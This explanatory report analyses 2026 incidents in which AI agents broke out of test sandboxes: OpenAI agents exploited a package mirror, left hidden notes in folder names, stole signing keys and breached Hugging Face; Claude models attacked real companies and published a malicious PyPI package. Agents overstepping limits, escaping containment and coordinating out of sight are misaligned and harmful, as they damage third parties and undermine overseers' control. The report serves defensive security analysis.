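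A model may also approve a dangerous request even when no one is attacking it. Tu and Tu report that users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted about 93% of its requests for permission, so Anthropic built a mode in which models decide instead. In Anthropic's own test, the models let through 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. In an outside stress test, they missed as many as 81%, and more than a third of actions never reached them. Both tests used cases chosen to be difficult, so everyday failure rates are probably lower.

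Having a person approve the model's proposals may not help much, because people soon stop reading frequent requests. However, most of the requests behind the 93% figure may have been harmless.

### Automatic updates

Rules need constant maintenance, and an AI whose only goal is to keep jobs running could respond to each denied request by granting more access, as a hurried administrator might. An intruder could then request something forbidden, wait for the AI to change the rules to allow it, and try again.

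Formal analysis can limit this. Before a new policy takes effect, a solver can search for any request that the new version allows but the old one did not. If there is none, the change only removes access. The worst result within that policy is then a blocked job, which the operator can fix by restoring the old version. If the solver finds such a request, a person has to approve the change and sees the request as an example of what it would permit. People would then review far fewer changes and could give each one more attention.

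The same check would help with changes made by others. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, Amazon accidentally gave a standard role for its support staff permission to read customers' stored files, not just descriptions of the data. Comparing the two versions would have produced a request to read a file, which is much easier to notice than one extra line in a long policy.

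## Whether the limits held against AI agents in 2026

The experiments with Progent and CaMeL tested whether an outsider could trick an agent that had office tools. In 2026, agents in real testing environments looked for ways around their limits without an outsider's direction. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct access to the internet, but they reached it through a shared service. Anthropic meant to keep its agents offline, but the barrier was never in place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave an agent internet access.

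All of these models ran without some of their usual safeguards, and most were taking tests in which the task was to break into something. The incidents are therefore most relevant to agents that are skilled at attacking systems and have a reason to try.

### The shared service in OpenAI's cluster

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. The package mirror that supplied its containers ran Artifactory. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face, which described the mirror as one of the agents' main permitted routes to the internet. An agent had to defeat only one service to get out, so k was 1 in the reach graph.

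The jobs' permissions on the mirror were also too broad. OpenAI's timeline calls their shared credential a "reader" credential, but agents could write files with it. In May, the agents began using the mirror to leave notes for one another, such as requests for missing files. OpenAI found that they did not need a security flaw to do this. A download-only permission should have blocked the notes.

By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. A month later, other agents used a second flaw to give the shared credential administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After the mirror crashed on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could send.

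The tighter rules failed early on July 8, 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, when an agent reached the internet through a different flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on July 6. Agents also started leaving notes again, this time in folder names. Willison reports that the release notes for an updated version of Artifactory credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. In the formula for the net gain in security, C covers flaws in new enforcement code. This includes flaws in a mirror that is the only barrier between agents and the internet, whatever the mirror's original purpose.

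OpenAI's outbound network controls worked better. On July 9, an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and then tried to connect to the internet directly. The controls blocked the connection, presumably because OpenAI enforced them somewhere the agent did not control. The agent then reached the internet through the mirror.

The agents also attacked other parts of OpenAI's cluster through the mirror. One replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with its own, so any job that fetched the image would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. On July 19, agents broke out of the mirror's container, became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 stored secrets. They also created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to services. These could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure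 to the internet, opening a new route through the boundary meant to contain the agents.

### Whether the test needed a package mirror

Some security engineers think the main mistake was in the cluster's design rather than in any particular rule. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a classic failure of isolation. OpenAI separated the agents from one another but let them all use a shared component with network access.

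A stronger version of the objection is that ExploitGym did not need a live package service. OpenAI could have built the necessary packages into the container images, which is close to the disconnected set-up that the NCSC prefers for high-risk work. OpenAI moved in this direction with its emergency measures in July, when it cut off all outgoing traffic from the research containers and later removed the mirror from their environment. But it had stopped the test by then, so these measures don't show that the tasks could run without a mirror. Preparing packages in advance seems practical for a fixed set of 898 tasks, but much less so for open-ended research.

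If the prepared packages lack something a task needs, the agent may look for it elsewhere. On May 8, an agent in a training run needed files from Google Drive, which the network rules blocked, so it tried to get them by attacking the mirror. ExploitGym had a similar problem, because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

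An agent has a reason to test every limit around it when its task is impossible, whether because it lacks a permission or because the task is badly designed. An overly strict rule mostly delays a human researcher, but a persistent agent may also respond to it by attacking the cluster, which adds to W, the harm from workarounds.

### Hugging Face's permissions

Once online, OpenAI's agents looked for solutions to their test at Hugging Face. They found other people's credentials on the public internet and used them to get in. From July 11 to 13, they ran code on 41 of the company's machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Two summaries of it, Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*,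 show which limits the agents ran into. The table combines these with OpenAI's findings.

| Limit at Hugging Face | Result |
|---|---|
| List of web addresses from which a dataset worker could load data | Held, but the agents got in by other means |
| Cloud permissions of the worker's node | Held: the provider refused every request to change something |
| The node's Kubernetes permissions | Held: an agent could read about its own node and pod, but not wider lists or secrets |
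| List of places allowed to connect to the main database | Held: two connection attempts failed |
| Rules for automatic software builds | Held in part |
| Block on containers requesting the node's credentials | Missing |
| Admission rule against privileged containers | Missing |
| Permissions of a connector shared by several clusters | Wrong: the connector had administrator rights |

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the credential store refused 84 operations. Intelliway and Anzenna both count the build rules as a success because they blocked a malicious script. According to OpenAI, however, an agent got the build system to run a small program that contacted an outside address, although no change reached the main code.

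The refused cloud requests show that the role was narrow, but not that it prevented any damage. Anzenna notes that the agents marked every destructive request as a dry run, which checks whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. If the role had been broader, the provider would have responded differently but still would not have carried out the requests.

A single permission can greatly expand what an agent can see. In one group of machines, an agent using a node's identity could see little beyond that node. Another agent used a worker's service account, which had permission to read the credential for the shared connector. With that credential, it could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

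The sources differ on how much control this gave the agents. OpenAI describes administrator-level access for reading one cluster's inventory. Anzenna writes that the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second. According to noze, somebody had mistakenly put the connector's account in the administrators' group. A separate connector credential for each cluster would have contained the damage even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

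The two missing limits also made each other worse. An agent that controlled a container could request the node's credentials and use them to act as the node in Kubernetes. A storage driver on the node had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule rejected privileged pods. Kubernetes' guidance warns about both permissions. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had since replaced the affected credentials and tightened its admission controls. According to noze, it also blocked containers across the cluster from accessing node credentials.

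The agents got through where a rule was wrong or missing. Anzenna concludes that the controls that held were mechanisms and those that failed required judgement, but this is too simple. The connector's administrator rights were also a mechanism, and they applied the wrong rule exactly as written. Even correct rules did not always stop the agents for long. The list of web addresses worked, but the same dataset software could also read local files and run code, and no rule prevented that.

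Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, roughly 12,700 of them from July 11 onward. Making many attempts helps an agent find a rule that is wrong, though it does not help against a correct permission, since the credential store can refuse the eighty-fourth request as easily as the first. In the earlier example of 200 rules, at least one was probably wrong, but an attacker still had to find it, and an agent that works all weekend is much more likely to find it. In the passage Willison quotes, Hugging Face concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

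SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedy is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. The incident supports least privilege more clearly than short-lived credentials. At both companies, agents stole a key that signs credentials and issued themselves new ones, so expiry times gave little protection. The permission that mattered most was permission to read the signing key. At OpenAI, an agent was able to create an administrator's credential on July 19 from signing material left behind by earlier activity.

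### OpenAI's new limits

OpenAI's August report describes changes that address most of these weaknesses:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Many jobs shared a credential for the mirror | OpenAI removed it from new jobs on July 5 and 6, before the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Containers relied on the node's kernel for isolation | High-risk code written by models must run in a virtual-machine sandbox |
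| The network block had a way around it | One layer of network isolation at the sandbox, and an independent one for the cluster |
| Agents could create new network routes | Technical controls prevent jobs and services from changing their own network boundaries |
| Shared services offered a route out | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing them |

The date in the first row matters because the agents reached Hugging Face after OpenAI had removed the shared credential. Sharing that credential had helped them coordinate and take over the mirror in June. Removing it was sensible but not enough while every job could still send requests to a flawed service.

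The virtual-machine rule covers the containers where models run code, but the container that agents escaped on July 19 belonged to the mirror. Giving separate kernels only to jobs would not have prevented that escape. The last row is therefore as important as the second, because a job in a strong sandbox can still attack a weak service it is allowed to contact.

The two network layers raise k only if they are independent. If one administrator's credential could change both, an agent would need to steal only that credential to defeat them. The ban on jobs changing their own boundaries is meant to prevent this. Although it protects a strong boundary, the ban is itself a fine-grained permission, because someone still has to decide which few identities may create a load balancer or edit a firewall rule.

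High-risk jobs may still use a service that supplies cached web pages. OpenAI had a web cache in May, and agents with access to it found six Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally published. The agents used them to create a repository on the site, and also set up a relay there and sent a Google search through it. This shows why a list of permitted addresses may be too coarse: it does not control which account an agent uses or whether the agent reads or writes. For research that only needs to look things up, a cache that blocks outgoing data would give narrower access.

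OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the new controls regularly, because changes made weeks apart can combine to open a gap. The August report includes no results from such tests and describes some of the changes as still under way. It is therefore evidence of what OpenAI thought had gone wrong, but not of how well the remedies work.

### Anthropic's missing barrier

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found three incidents in six of those runs. All three involved tests from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

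In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

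A model used the connection to break into something in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not the barrier's failure rate, because it leaves out runs in which the connection was open but no model used it to break in. The first search also missed an incident from January 2026. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity, leaving the total at four incidents in seven runs. Neither company had noticed the open connections before late July.

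Nothing was blocking the agents' network access. A sentence in a prompt is not a permission, because no software enforces it. In this case the sentence may have made things worse, since the models treated evidence that the systems were real as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. Instructions are clearer, but a model can still ignore them.

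The case is strong evidence for checking settings and for simple isolation, but it provides little evidence about fine-grained permissions. A single rule blocking all outgoing connections would have been enough, and a tester could have noticed it was missing by trying to open a public website from inside the container. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

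Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default.
- The only permitted outside connection is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
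- Before the evaluation, the tester has the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if it goes outside its scope.

The permitted connection to the model is still a possible route out of the sandbox, as OpenAI's mirror was, so the service that handles it needs to withstand attacks from inside. Checking that tasks are solvable would not have been an obvious security measure a few years ago, but it follows from what agents did when their tasks were impossible.

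Anthropic had already been tightening its own clusters since April by reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, blocking outgoing traffic by default and retiring shared internal services. These controls did not apply to the machines where the incidents happened, which belonged to another company's testing environment. That environment had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, which protected Anthropic's own data, but no similar separation protected everyone else on the internet.

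Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes in its internal tests. Models had made use of some of these errors, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. This is modest evidence that several layers of protection can make a single mistake less harmful, though Anthropic does not say how many errors it found or how far the models tried to go.

### Deliberate internet access in the AISI test

On August 4, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's brief account, AISI had intentionally given the model internet access, so a check of the network settings would have found nothing wrong. Isolating the model would have prevented the actions, but it would also have removed the internet access that AISI had chosen to include in its test.

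Narrow rules could have helped if AISI knew in advance which addresses the model needed. Even so, agents could do unwanted things on a site they were allowed to visit, as the web cache at OpenAI shows. If the test required the open internet, a short list of allowed addresses would not have covered everything the model needed.

AI control researchers expect that the access a useful agent needs for its work will generally be broad enough to cause harm. Anthropic's new rules treat this situation as an exception. When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Permissions can still reduce what a monitor has to watch, for instance by keeping payment details and unrelated credentials out of the container.

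### How each remedy would have changed the outcome

The three cases support different remedies because the limits failed in different ways:

| Case | Narrower permissions | Stronger isolation | Checking the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cluster | Would have blocked the early notes and made runs easier to trace, but not fixed the mirror's flaws | Removing the mirror would have closed the main route out | A test of direct internet access would have passed; an attack on the mirror could have exposed the problem |
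| Hugging Face | Would have kept the agents in far fewer machines | Separate credentials and networks for each cluster would have had a similar effect | A review of administrator accounts could have found the connector's rights |
| Anthropic | Unnecessary if the network block had worked | Would have prevented the incidents | A simple connection test would have found the error |
| AISI | Could have reduced the harm if the test had a known list of targets | Would have conflicted with the test's design | Nothing to find, since the setting matched the intention |

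The strongest evidence for fine-grained permissions comes from Hugging Face, where the agents were already inside and the rules on each identity determined how far they could go. The evidence for isolation is stronger at the edge of a testing environment, where the question was whether agents could get out and the most effective change was to remove a connection. The two remedies overlap, because giving each cluster its own credential both narrows permissions and strengthens isolation.

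Different kinds of failure need different checks. OpenAI's direct network block was in place and working, so comparing the settings with the plan would have revealed no problem. Only an attack on the mirror would have shown that the plan itself was inadequate. The agents in effect carried out that attack in June, and OpenAI received an alert. Testing is of little use if nobody has the authority, or sees the need, to stop the work when a test fails.

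### Limits that worked and failures nobody noticed

These cases are not a representative sample, because they became public when something went wrong. An agent that tries a forbidden address, gets an error and returns to its task does not prompt a detailed public report. The incidents therefore make limits in general look weaker than they are. They can show how a limit fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often limits fail.

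There is also a bias in the other direction, because some failures go unnoticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned of its own role. OpenAI found some credentials during an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. If OpenAI's agents had been less conspicuous, perhaps neither company would have made the connection.

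Hugging Face's records partly correct for the first bias because they include both refused and successful requests. But the 84 refusals can't be counted as 84 prevented thefts, because an agent may repeat one request many times or get the refused data another way. Most of the detailed accounts also come from the companies involved or from firms that sell security services. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in OpenAI's case and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's.

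OpenAI's planned automated attacks could supply better figures if the company published how many independent attempts it made against each limit, how many succeeded, and how long the gaps stayed open. Failed attempts would matter as much as successful ones, and incident reports mostly leave them out.
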